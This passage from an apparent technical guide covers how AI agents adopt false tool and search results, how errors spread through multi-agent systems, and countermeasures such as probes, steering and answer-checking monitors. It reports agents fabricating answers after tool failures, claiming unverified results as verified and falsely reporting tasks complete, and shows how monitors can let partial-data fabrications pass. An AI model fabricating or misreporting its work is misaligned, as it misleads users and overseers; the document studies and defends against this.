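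Each cell shows two changes in percentage points, first in accuracy when the results are correct and then in how often the model adopts false results. A good method would keep the first number near zero and make the second clearly negative.

| Method | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | −1.2 / −1.2 | −11.0 / +12.1 | −7.2 / −6.1 |
| Imitation with resisting examples | −2.2 / −4.5 | −8.9 / +9.7 | −3.6 / +4.4 |
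| Preference training | −1.7 / −4.8 | −0.7 / −1.4 | −0.2 / −1.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | −0.7 / −2.5 | +0.2 / +2.4 | 0.0 / +0.8 |

Only preference training lowered adoption in all three models, and in two of them the drop was too small to rule out chance. Imitation made GPT-OSS-20B worse on both measures. One possible reason is that the imitation examples all came from Qwen3-30B and may have suited the other models poorly.

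A fifth method, distillation, trains a model to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each word. It did the most damage, lowering Gemma-4-12B's accuracy with correct search results from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, while the model's adoption rate rose slightly. The trained versions also received the false answer in far fewer runs, so they had probably become less likely to search.

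These experiments were small, with 258 examples in the larger imitation set and 327 pairs for preference training, so they don't show that training can't work. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) had better results with a different kind of reinforcement learning. Its method generates answers to the same question with and without retrieved text, then compares them to teach the model when to ignore that text. It beat the best earlier methods by 22.89% when the retrieved text was false and performed no worse when the text was accurate. That test used retrieved passages, and we don't yet know whether the method works as well for an agent that chooses its own searches.

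Training has also worked on the narrower problem of repetition. Schuster and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B to give the same answers to repeated text as the original model gave without repetition:

loss = 0.2 × D(*T*ₙ, *S*ₙ) + 0.8 × D(*T*ₙ, *S*ᵣ)

*T* is the original model's answer probabilities, and *S* is the copy's. The subscript *n* means no repetition, and *r* means that one table appears twice. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the copy's ordinary behavior close to the original's, and the second penalizes the copy for changing its answer when text repeats.

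Combined with an instruction to consider the sources, this training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. The trained model kept at least 72.5% of the original preferences between sources, including for types of source that weren't in the training data. The model only has to learn to ignore repetition, which should never matter. This is easier than learning to resist falsehoods in general, because the training doesn't require knowing which claim is true.

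### What a probe can detect

While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some piece of information from them. Yang and colleagues recorded the activations of three open models just after the code executor returned its first result, before the models wrote anything more. They used only runs in which the model went on to repeat the result, whether or not it was correct.

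The probes separated correct from false results almost perfectly. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.997 for Qwen3-30B, 0.993 for GPT-OSS-20B and 1.000 (rounded) for Gemma-4-31B. Each probe's test problems differed from its training problems, so it could not have memorized the answers.

The activations therefore contained information that distinguished the false results, yet the models still repeated them. The experiment doesn't establish that the models knew the results were false, because a probe shows only that information is present. It doesn't show that the model uses that information to choose its answer, or that it represents anything like "this number is wrong".

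The probes might have picked up something simpler. The problems asked for three decimal places, and multiplying a rounded number by an arbitrary factor usually produces extra digits unless the software rounds again. A probe could detect the extra digits without any information about the correct answer. Qwen3-30B's score makes this more plausible. The model solved only 66% of the problems unaided, and some planted errors were as small as 1%, so a probe that relied on the model's own solutions should have made more mistakes.

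A stronger test would give correct and false results the same number of digits, then try the probe on a kind of error that wasn't in its training data, such as a bug in the program. The written reasoning of the two Qwen models is still the better evidence that models sometimes have the right answer and don't use it. That reasoning often contained the correct value when the models submitted the executor's false one.

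### Steering internal activations

Yang and colleagues also tried to change the models' behavior by altering their activations, a technique called steering. They averaged the difference between activations after false and correct results, which gave them a direction, and added a multiple of it while the model was writing:

new activation = old activation + *α* × *g* × *u*

Here *u* is the direction scaled to length 1, *g* is the average distance between the two groups along it, and *α* sets the strength. A positive *α* makes every result look more like a false one to the rest of the network. The table shows the outcome on 100 new arithmetic problems.

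| Model | Strength *α* | Accuracy, correct results (%) | Adoption, false results (%) | Accuracy, false results (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0 | 100 | 58 | 23 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.25 | 100 | 45 | 29 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 100 | 28 | 17 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.25 | 99 | 25 | 7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1 | 24 | 23 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 | 100 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.25 | 99 | 42 | 29 |
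| GPT-OSS-20B | 1 | 87 | 31 | 27 |

Mild steering helped Qwen, but the strongest setting left it almost unable to use the calculator. The 3% adoption rate at that setting would look like a success without the accuracy figures. In Gemma, mild steering lowered adoption slightly but more than halved accuracy when the calculator's result was false, so the model mostly replaced one wrong answer with another.

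Steering Gemma in the opposite direction, at *α* = −0.5, raised its accuracy with false results from 17% to 36% and barely changed adoption. If the direction simply represented distrust, Gemma should have done worse. A direction that separates two groups well is evidently not always a reliable way to steer a model.

Only people with access to a model's weights can use steering or this kind of probe. It may be safer to use the probe to trigger a recalculation, since a false alarm would take some time but leave the model unchanged. Yang and colleagues didn't test this, and the probe would first have to work on natural errors.

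### What to try first and how to spot over-correction

It makes sense to start with the text around the provider's output, since changing it doesn't require the receiver to judge what is true. Developers can remove duplicate passages, use one neutral label consistently, and avoid presenting a machine's output as an expert's opinion.

The next step is an instruction like "Verify", which names an action to take when a result conflicts with what the model already has. It works best if the receiver can get independent evidence, for example from a second search engine. "Compare" is a reasonable choice for arithmetic, where it had no downside in Yang's tests, but a poor one for recent facts. Reliability labels are worth adding when the developer has measurements to base them on. Training and steering need far more testing and could damage abilities unrelated to the provider, so they can wait until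 the simpler measures have failed.

Over-correction shows up only in tests with correct output. A tester can run the same questions with and without the new instruction, once with correct output and once with false output, and count the answers that change in each direction. A small net change may be due to chance.

It also helps to count calls to the provider and unfinished answers. A drop in calls after the change may mean the receiver is avoiding the provider instead of checking it, as Qwen3-30B seems to have done. Among GPT-OSS-20B's runs with false results, the share that ended without a usable answer rose from 23% to 41% at the strongest steering setting, which lowered adoption without making the model better at recognizing errors.

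The questions that went from right to wrong are worth examining. If most of them concern events after the receiver's training ended, the instruction is making it rely on its outdated memory over the information it is given, and the developer can limit the instruction to older facts or calculations.

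## Trace an error through several steps and models

In a system with several models, one model's output becomes the next one's input. A false search result can pass into a sub-agent's summary, then into a plan and then into a report. At each step, a model can correct the error, repeat it or build new errors on it, so how often a single model adopts an error doesn't show how often the error reaches the user.

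### Weakened, kept or amplified

The simplest measure compares the two ends of the chain:

amplification factor = error score of the last output / error score of the first output

A factor below 1 means the chain weakened the error, a factor near 1 means it left the error about the same, and a factor above 1 means it amplified the error. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) calculated this factor for 500 chains of two or three language models. Each model received the original question and everything the earlier models had written. Software split each answer into single claims and gave the answer an error score from 0 to 1.

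| Chain | Error score, first answer | Error score, last answer | Amplification factor | Factual accuracy, first → last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models | 0.413 | 0.345 | 0.84 | 79.5 → 79.0 |
| Three models | 0.422 | 0.272 | 0.64 | 78.9 → 76.9 |

The error score fell, but so did factual accuracy. Tracking single claims from one model to the next gives a likely reason. In 54.6% of the steps, the next model corrected or weakened the claim, and in 7.3% it made the claim worse. In another 15.2%, it deleted the claim or spoiled a correct one. Deleting claims can lower an error score without improving accuracy.

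The averages also suggest that the order of the models never changed. GPT-5.3's average score equals the average for first answers, and LLaMA-3-70B's equals the average for third answers, both to six decimal places. So the improvement may come from putting a more careful model last rather than from passing answers along. The score also relies partly on embeddings, which barely distinguish a true sentence from a copy with one wrong date.

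### How REPA predicts the spread of an error

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, predict how far an error will spread from measurements of each agent. In their systems, an agent is a language model with a fixed role, such as checking another agent's answer. Their method, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), has four steps:

1. Run the system twice on the same question with the same settings, once with clean material and once with an added error.
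2. Compare the two versions of every agent's input and output. Another language model scores the difference from 0 to 1 for each of four kinds of error, such as factual errors and irrelevant content.
3. Repeat this on about 100 examples and fit two sets of weights for each agent. One set describes how strongly changes in the source material and in other agents' messages show up in the agent's full input. The other describes how strongly changes in that input show up in its output.
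4. For a new question, measure the error only where it enters. Multiply the weights along each route from there to the final answer, then add up the routes.

With a single error score, the calculation for each agent is:

input change = *a*₀ × source change + Σ *a*ᵤ × output change of agent *u*

output change = *m* × input change

The sum covers every agent *u* that sends this agent a message. REPA fits the weights *a* and *m* to the observed changes, with a small penalty on large weights and no negative weights. With four kinds of error, each weight becomes a small matrix, so a factual error in the input can predict irrelevant content in the output. If agents send work back for revision, each new round counts as a new agent, which keeps the routes from looping.

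In an imaginary chain of three agents, a false document changes the source material by 0.5. Agent 1 reads only the document, while agents 2 and 3 each get half their input from the previous agent's message and half from their own copy of the document. Agent 1 passes changes on at full strength, agent 2 halves them, and agent 3 makes them 20% larger. The error can be in agent 1's copy alone or in all three copies.

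| Agent | *m* | Error given to agent 1 only: input → output | Error given to all three: input → output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 → 0.125 | 0.5 → 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.0625 → 0.075 | 0.375 → 0.45 |

The final change is six times as large when all three agents read the false document. Agent 3's input is then 0.375, with 0.125 coming from agent 2's message (0.5 × 0.25) and 0.25 from its own copy (0.5 × 0.5). Its own copy accounts for 0.30 of the final change of 0.45, so even a perfect correction by agent 2 would remove only a third of the change.

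### Shared errors do much more damage

Yu and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested three Qwen models in six arrangements, including a simple sequence, a vote and a debate. They used questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when all the agents that read the shared material got the same false version, compared with about 2 to 4 points when only one agent got it.

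The largest model was the most accurate on clean material in every arrangement, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was shared. The loss also depended heavily on the arrangement. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh of agents but only from 34% to 28% in a system with rounds of feedback.

This matters for systems that run one search and send the results to every agent. The agents all have the same false evidence, even though they may seem to check one another's work. Having one agent run its own search with a different provider would give the others a chance to notice a conflict.

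REPA predicted well which conditions would spread errors most. The rank correlation between predicted and measured spread was 0.83 to 0.85 across the three models (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). A simpler method that ignored the agents between the source and the final answer reached only 0.36 to 0.58.

REPA was less good at predicting the size of the changes. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the simpler method. Across ten subject areas, the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 and the average error from 0.02 to 0.49. A developer could therefore use REPA to compare two designs, but not to guarantee that an error will stay below a given limit.

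REPA also predicts how much the text changes, not how often a right answer becomes wrong. The scoring behind these predictions wasn't fully blind. The language model that scored the changes had information about which error the researchers had added, though it was instructed not to treat this as evidence.

### One false result followed by honest ones

A single agent can also carry an error through many steps, because each tool result stays in its context. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a 2026 study, started with runs in which an agent had answered a HotpotQA question correctly. The researchers replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, then let the agent continue with its tools working normally. They did this in 3,175 runs with three models and six kinds of replacement.

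The agents still reached the right answer in 87.5% of the runs the researchers could judge. In 54.8% of those judged runs, or about five in eight recoveries, they did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94–98% of cases, depending on the condition, and Llama-3.3-70B in 71–78%. The agents often noticed when evidence was missing or plainly irrelevant, but usually failed to notice when fluent evidence was wrong.

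These conditions are favorable because the agents had already shown that they could answer every question with accurate tools. Silent recovery also leaves no warning in the log that a provider failed, so the same fault can return on a harder question.

Zhang and colleagues compared errors that persist with errors that later evidence can correct. The table shows scores out of 100 on HotpotQA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The scores are based on how many words the model's answers share with the right ones.

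| What the search tool returned | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct pages every time | 44.8 |
| A misleading page first, then correct pages | 39.1 |
| No evidence | 22.3 |
| Related but unhelpful pages every time | 9.5 |
| Text from the wrong pages every time | 4.7 |

One misleading page lowered the model's score by less than 6 points, and the model still did much better than with no evidence. When it kept getting misleading pages, it did far worse than with no evidence. A faulty calculator that returned the same wrong number each time the model repeated a calculation had a similar effect. Accuracy on arithmetic word problems was 83% with a working calculator, 52% with no usable feedback and 14% with the faulty one.

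GPT-4o did fairly well when only the first search result was false, but it failed almost completely when every result was false. In the second case, it used an average of 7.8 of its 8 allowed steps, so it was apparently still searching for better results when it ran out.

Qwen's results are harder to interpret. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues found that a false first result alone caused a large share of the total damage to this model. That doesn't fit well with the small loss in the table. The replacement text may explain the difference, since a related page probably misleads a search less than unrelated text does.

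The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict failure from the first search, using features such as how many words the question shared with the result. It scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When correct pages followed the misleading one, the score dropped to 0.52, so failure no longer depended much on the first search.

One of the features was how often the model hedged, and for Qwen, more hedging in the first step was associated with failure rather than recovery. This finding and the silent recoveries mean that the tone of an agent's reasoning is a poor guide to whether it has dealt with a bad result.

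### Why adoption rates and recovery rates differ

In the search test by Yang and colleagues, plausible errors made 14 models give up 56.4% of the answers they could get right unaided. In *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, only 12.5% of the judged runs ended with a wrong answer. The most likely reason for the difference is that Yang and colleagues altered every relevant search result, so the models never received clean evidence, while the agents in the other study could find it on their next call.

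A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *q* be the share of cases in which clean evidence arrives after the false item:

share of answers that become wrong ≈ (1 − *q*) × 56.4% + *q* × 12.5%

About 17% of the answers become wrong if clean evidence follows in nine cases out of ten, compared with about 52% if it follows in only one out of ten. These figures are only an illustration, because the two studies used different models and questions.

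An error inventory is more useful if it records whether the next call would repeat each fault. An outdated database, an ignored filter and a sub-agent that always returns the same summary all cause repeated errors. A model can usually recover from one bad page among several good ones.

*When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that tools do harm mostly on questions where the model already has stronger support for its own answer than the tool is likely to offer. The model's readiness to revise, which helps when its answer is weak, can then lead it to replace a strong answer.

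### When contradicting evidence goes unused

Correct evidence doesn't help if the agent never requests it. *RITE* placed an error at the same point in a recorded shopping workflow for each of ten models, then let them continue. At each of 167 such points, the models received the right value, a plausible wrong value or an explicit failure.

The wrong value roughly halved task success compared with the right value, and did more harm than the explicit failure. An agent answering a HotpotQA question has to keep searching anyway and may come across the truth, but in the shopping tasks the agent usually had to go back to an earlier tool unprompted. Even when the models identified the value as possibly wrong, they often didn't repeat the call, and they sometimes failed to use the corrected value after getting it.

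The benchmark leaves out faults caused by outdated values, because nothing the agent sees could reveal that they are outdated. Its results therefore don't cover the stale records that a real shop or database is likely to return.

Agents may fail to act on evidence of an error even when it is already in their context. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 95 failed runs, almost all from two systems in which several agents answer questions together. In 68 of the runs (72%), the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 88% of those 68, no agent acted on it. Usually the agents never mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

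An agent, tool or checker flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, and agents responded in 34. None of the responses fully removed the false belief. Typically, the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the underlying assumption, so they returned to the same loop.

These results don't conflict with a recovery rate of 87.5%, because the sample included only failed runs. Suppose 100 runs contain contradicting evidence and the agents use it successfully in 87. A study of the other 13 would exclude those recoveries and find unused evidence in nearly every run.

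In 40 of the runs, the first fault was a bad decision despite adequate information, and in 25 an agent made something up. Only 8 began with a fault in an interface or an outside system, so faulty tools weren't the main cause of the failures. Wang and colleagues used a single language model, Claude, to label each run, and had no human check on most of its labels.

### Wrong drafts keep their pull

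An agent that has recognized an error may still be influenced by it. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models an incorrect attempt at each problem and told them to check it before writing their own answer.

The table shows accuracy on 21 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition and on 653 rounds of the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. The researchers kept only problems that open models sometimes got right and sometimes wrong.

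| Model | Competition, no draft (%) | With one wrong draft (%) | Game of 24, no draft (%) | With one wrong draft (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4 | 99.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 84.8 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 65.5 | 79.5 | 56.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 48.5 | 77.3 | 56.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 20.5 | 78.3 | 41.6 |

The open models in the table lost between 12 and 38 points. The two frontier models lost much less, and Gemini lost nothing on these problems. The effect may well be even smaller in newer models, but there are so few competition problems that small differences are weak evidence.

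Accuracy still dropped on most of the tasks when the prompt included a warning that the draft was wrong and an instruction not to copy it. Among models that correctly judged the draft to be wrong, the Nemotron models largely recovered, while GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than without a draft.

A solution to the Game of 24 can be drawn as a tree of operations, and the number of edits needed to turn one tree into another measures how different they are. When models saw a wrong draft first, their solutions were closer to that draft than the solutions they wrote without it. This suggests that the models tended to reuse the draft's structure, though they weren't simply copying its wrong answer.

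This can make repeated revision harmful. GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate as it kept revising its own answer, while taking a majority vote over separate attempts made it more accurate.

Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of cleaning the context. On the competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy rose from 20.5% to 45.8% when it kept only the useful steps of the draft, and to 62.2% when it rewrote the draft first, slightly above its score with no draft. On a set of science questions, however, the model scored only 33.3% after rewriting, compared with 47.0% without a draft. Both methods at least double the computation required. Further training also helped, but made the model worse at using correct drafts.

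Removing a known error from the context therefore seems safer than labeling it and leaving it there. The error doesn't always have a strong effect, though. In the test by Tao and Yin, reviewing earlier work with correct data went almost as well as starting over. Redoing a data analysis with new numbers is probably easier than finding a new approach to a hard problem.

### Estimate the risk that each agent inherits

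After a run, a developer may want to know which agents' outputs to check first. An agent's own confidence isn't enough to decide this, because the agent may have reasoned well from a false message.

One method, PropUQ-MAS, treats an error as a kind of contamination. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe how it combines an agent's own uncertainty with the risk in each message and the chance that the agent accepted the message. In its basic form, with one sender, this is:

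risk = 1 − (1 − own uncertainty) × (1 − acceptance × sender's risk)

Suppose an agent's own uncertainty is 10%, the sender has a 40% risk of being wrong, and the agent has a 50% chance of accepting the sender's message. The agent's risk is then 1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.4), or 28%. Under this formula, a riskier sender never lowers the agent's risk. In some cases it does, because an agent that rejects a message is more likely to be right when the message was false.

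The alternative that Ganguly and colleagues propose, IE-Prop, learns two effects for each exchange between agents. One applies if the sender was right (*δ*₀) and the other if it was wrong (*δ*₁). A text encoder reads the question, both agents' roles and both outputs, and a small network turns the result into the two numbers. The calculation uses log-odds, ln(*r* / (1 − *r*)) for a risk *r*:

receiver's log-odds of error = *b* + (1 − *r*ₛ) × *δ*₀ + *r*ₛ × *δ*₁

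Here *b* is the receiver's own score, and *r*ₛ is the sender's estimated risk. With several senders, the method adds their effects. It starts with the first agent and works forward, so the risk an agent passes on includes the risk it inherited.

Suppose the receiver rejected a message, and *b* is −1, which corresponds to a risk of 27%. Rejecting a correct message raises the receiver's risk, so *δ*₀ is +2, and rejecting a false one lowers it, so *δ*₁ is −1. If the sender's risk was 10%, the receiver's log-odds are −1 + 1.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, which is a risk of 67%. If the sender's risk was 80%, the log-odds are −1 + 0.4 − 0.8 = −1.4, which is a risk of 20%.

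The tests used systems of four agents built from small Qwen3 models. The score measured how well a method separated right final answers from wrong ones, with guessing at 0.5. IE-Prop scored about 0.05 higher on average than the established method. Carrying risk forward through a sequence of agents, instead of looking only at the last exchange, raised the average score from 0.631 to 0.655.

These scores are modest. On medical questions with the smallest model, IE-Prop was hardly better than guessing, and PropUQ-MAS did better than IE-Prop in several tests with the largest model. IE-Prop also needs training runs with a label for each agent's answer, and it can score an exchange only after the receiver has replied. It may be useful for choosing which finished runs to review first, but not for approving answers without a check.

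### Find where the fault entered

The agent whose output looks worst isn't always the one that caused the problem. REPA includes a rule that subtracts the decline an agent probably inherited:

unexplained decline = agent's decline − Σ (weight × sender's decline)

Suppose the first agent's output gets worse by 0.6 and the second agent's by 0.7, with a weight of 0.9 between them. The first agent's decline explains 0.54 (0.9 × 0.6) of the second's, which leaves 0.16 unexplained. No earlier agent explains the first agent's decline, so its full 0.6 is unexplained. The first agent is therefore the better place to look for the error, even though the second declined more.

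Yu and colleagues tested this by disabling the first agent, so that it returned only a placeholder. Their rule located the fault in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose output changed most, and it gave fewer false alarms (5% versus 23%). In a related test, accuracy was about 17% with some agents disabled. Restoring only the agent the rule selected raised it to about 31%, almost the level of the intact system. But a placeholder is much easier to recognize than a plausible false sentence, so the rule still needs to be tested on silent errors.

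People who read logs can also choose a step that comes after the error began. Wang and colleagues compared the origins they recorded in 88 runs with the steps that human labelers had marked as decisive. The two matched in 40 runs. In 37, the recorded origin was earlier, typically by three steps, usually because the marked step acted on a wrong assumption that was already in a plan or list of facts. In the other 11, the recorded origin was later. In most of those, the agents had repaired the marked error, and a different one caused the failure.

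Sometimes the software surrounding the agents writes the final answer. In 26 of 58 runs from one system, the model provider's content filter rejected a request and stopped the run, and in 25 of these the software then printed its own answer. In 21 of those 25 runs, human annotators blamed an agent that had nothing to do with the crash. Such events are worth checking for first because a simple text search can find them.

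After that, a developer can search backward from the false statement in the final answer to the first place it appears. If it came from a provider, the provider's raw output will contain it. If the raw output is correct, the next model misread it or made something up. A provenance record, which lists each statement's provider and source, makes this search much quicker.

The earliest appearance of the false item is only a possible cause of the wrong answer. To test it, the developer can replace the false item with the true one and rerun the system from that point several times, then rerun it as many times without the change. If the answer is right much more often with the true item, the error there was a cause. If the answer stays wrong, there may be another fault, as Wang and colleagues found in 34 of their 95 runs.

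## Check the final answer and recover from bad input

Screens miss some false items, and the receiving model repeats many of them. A check on the finished answer is the last chance to catch these errors before a user or another program acts on them. When an answer fails the check, the system needs a way to recover, such as getting better data or reporting that it has none.

### What agents do after a tool fails

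In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server. Each task had a known answer and an alternative way to reach it. In each test run, software introduced one of nine faults into a chosen tool call. After a timeout, a network error or a locked database, a retry worked half the time. The other six faults, such as a refused permission or a partial result, recurred on every retry.

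The researchers sorted 2,100 runs into three outcomes: correct answers, fabrications (wrong or unsupported answers stated as fact), and honest failures (the agent reports that it couldn't get the information, or gives no answer).

| Agent | Correct (%) | Fabricated (%) | Honest failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6 | 5.5 | 26.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9 | 19.0 | 18.1 |
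| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9 | 25.9 | 55.2 |
| All four | 45.6 | 17.3 | 37.1 |

DeepSeek-V4 and Haiku recovered about equally often, but Haiku fabricated more than three times as often. Counting only correct answers would not have shown this difference.

The kind of fault mattered even more than the model.

| Fault | Correct (%) | Fabricated (%) | Honest failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | 39.5 | 38.3 | 22.2 |
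| Timeout | 60.0 | 14.7 | 25.3 |
| Malformed output | 55.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| Database locked | 55.3 | 6.1 | 38.6 |
| Login required | 33.3 | 13.2 | 53.4 |
| Permission refused | 6.6 | 15.3 | 78.1 |

The 38.3% for partial results is probably too low. In 84 of the 307 runs where the agent made the targeted call, the fault changed nothing, for example because the tool had returned only one row.

### Why a fragment misleads more than a refusal

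Kaynar and colleagues found that agents made things up more often after few retries than after many. When a call kept visibly failing, agents that retried it at most once fabricated in 20.7% of runs, compared with 7.0% for those that retried it three or more times. When a call returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated it at most once in 91% of runs. They usually accepted the data the first time they received it and built an answer on it, which the researchers call "silent ingestion".

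The nine faults differ in many ways, so the researchers also ran a test that changed only the returned content. The same call in the same task returned a misleading part of the data, a valid but empty result, or a message that the data was unavailable.

| Returned content | Correct (%) | Fabricated (%) | Honest failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data | 42.0 | 35.2 | 22.8 |
| Empty result | 55.6 | 19.8 | 24.7 |
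| Refusal | 60.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

Honest failures were about equally common in all three cases. The refusal mostly led to more correct answers, presumably because it prompted agents to look elsewhere, while partial data gave them no reason to keep looking. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a refusal. The difference was slight for the smallest Llama model, which fabricated in 37% of runs with partial data and 33% with a refusal.

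This suggests that, as a simple precaution, a tool that can detect an incomplete result should return an error instead of the fragment, or at least clearly mark the fragment as incomplete.

### Four checks on a finished answer

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor with two parts. The first is a supervisor, a stronger language model that reviews each step once an error has appeared and can send the agent corrections. The second is a check on the finished answer, with four stages:

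1. Software extracts the main values from the answer and looks for them in the tool outputs. If none of them appears anywhere, it rejects the answer.
2. If the answer states no value that software can check, the agent has to restate its result.
3. If the answer is a sum, average or count, software recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects a mismatch. This happens before any rejection at stage 1, because a correct total may not appear in any tool output.
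4. A language model checks only whether the answer addresses the question the user asked.

Each rejection comes with an explanation, and the agent can revise its answer once. An earlier version asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated, and it rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones. The model couldn't reliably judge this, whereas software can easily search for a number or add up a column.

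Stage 1 is lenient, since a single matching value is enough. An answer with a real date and an invented price could pass.

The table compares the monitor with two simpler changes to the agents, an instruction to be honest and the removal of step-by-step reasoning.

| Set-up | Correct (%) | Fabricated (%) | Fabricated after a partial result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.6 | 17.3 | 38.3 |
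| Full monitor | 56.3 | 10.8 | 32.1 |
| Monitor without stage 4 | 54.7 | 13.4 | 40.7 |
| Instruction to be honest | 44.9 | 13.7 | 40 |
| No step-by-step reasoning | 45.5 | 25.6 | 52 |

The full monitor's gain comes from the supervisor and the answer check together, so it doesn't show how much the four stages achieve alone. Fabrication fell for all four agents, but Haiku's share of correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points. Some wrongful rejections happened because stage 3 misread what it had to calculate, for example when the task asked for a converted total.

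The monitor is weakest on partial results, which cause the most fabrication. In one run, an agent had to add up a company's revenue, but the tool returned only half of the rows. The agent reported $32,000 instead of the true total of $48,750. Recalculating the sum from the returned rows also gives $32,000, so the wrong answer passes the check. The supervisor doesn't help either, because it acts only after a visible error, and it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault.

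Catching this mistake takes information from outside the returned rows, such as a separate count of how many there should be.

### Instructions and a status line

Under the honesty instruction, agents had to report unavailable data and never invent a value. This worked best when the tool returned an explicit error, such as a refused permission, where fabrication fell from 15% to 6%. It didn't help with partial results, because agents can't report missing data they haven't noticed.

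Removing step-by-step reasoning left the share of correct answers unchanged but raised fabrication by 8.3 points, so the agents made up answers where they would otherwise have admitted failure. Written reasoning seems to give an agent a chance to notice that a result looks incomplete. Developers who turn reasoning off to save money should therefore test for fabrication as well as accuracy.

A more specific instruction did better in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. It required the model to begin its answer with a line giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED. This reduced the share of dishonest answers from 14.10% to 0.87%. An answer counted as dishonest if it made up a value, passed on an unusable one or gave a false reason for having none. Instructions that asked the model to verify the result, but gave it no way to declare failure, left the rate at 4.51% and 6.54%.

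Software can read the line and stop the answer or warn the user. When a model wrote FAILED, the rest of its answer was honest more than 99% of the time. When it left the line out, it fabricated almost half the time, so a missing line is also a warning sign. But every tool result in this test was unusable, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would write FAILED about a good result.

Cut-off data was also far less harmful here, leading to dishonest answers in 3.5% of cases, compared with a 38.3% fabrication rate for partial results in the other study. This is probably because the cut came before the requested value, so the value was clearly missing. A model given half a table of revenue could still calculate a total, so the status line may help less with totals and counts than with single values.

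### Checks in a shop and a hospital

A search of the tool outputs would miss most of the shopping errors in *RITE*, because the false value came from a tool. In one case, the record of an article about stocks had the category "cat". The agent concluded that the user was interested in pets and recommended cat food and litter.

Wrong categories were the hardest errors to handle. Agents kept 18% of their normal success rate when a category was too broad or too narrow, compared with 61% when the false value was a similar product or other entity. A category rarely looks wrong by itself, so a checker has to compare it with everything else known about the user.

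The researchers asked three models to consider whether each tool result was trustworthy before using it. The models noticed more errors and repeated more tool calls, but their success rates rose only modestly, and Claude Opus 4.8's didn't rise at all.

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed rules with a language-model checker. Six agents wrote entries for simulated patient records, such as one stating whether anyone had told a doctor about an urgent finding. In about half the cases, one document contained a plausible but misleading statement. For example, a transfer letter put a collapsed lung on the wrong side.

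One set-up had only standard checks, such as who may write to a record. The next added 11 rules, such as requiring a cited report to exist and be current. The last also had a language model compare each entry with the sources before the system saved it.

| Set-up | Runs with a serious error (%) | Blocks that were justified |
|---|---|---|
| Standard checks only | 19.4 | No blocks |
| Rules added | 16.7 | 71 of 196 |
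| Rules and language-model checker | 13.2 | 191 of 595 |

Together, the rules and the checker prevented about a third of the serious errors. The effect of the rules alone was too small to rule out chance. About two thirds of the blocks were unnecessary, but agents could revise their entries, so the share of tasks completed correctly didn't measurably fall. In a hospital where a person reviews each block, the unnecessary ones would be a bigger problem.

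Even with both safeguards, 17.4% of the runs with a misleading document ended in a serious error. The agents had usually read that document, and 58% of their serious false statements in these cases cited it as the source. A rule that requires a citation can't catch those statements. Replacing the checker with a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, didn't reduce errors further in the two agents tested, so the problem is probably the misleading evidence more than the checker's ability.

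The cases were synthetic, and the main comparison averages over all six agents because the effects on single agents were too uncertain. Still, the timing of the errors helps decide where to put a check. Of the serious errors, 45% arose when an agent wrote the entry and 55% when it reported the task as complete. A system that checks only the entry would miss a false claim that the work is finished.

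### How reliable are the grades?

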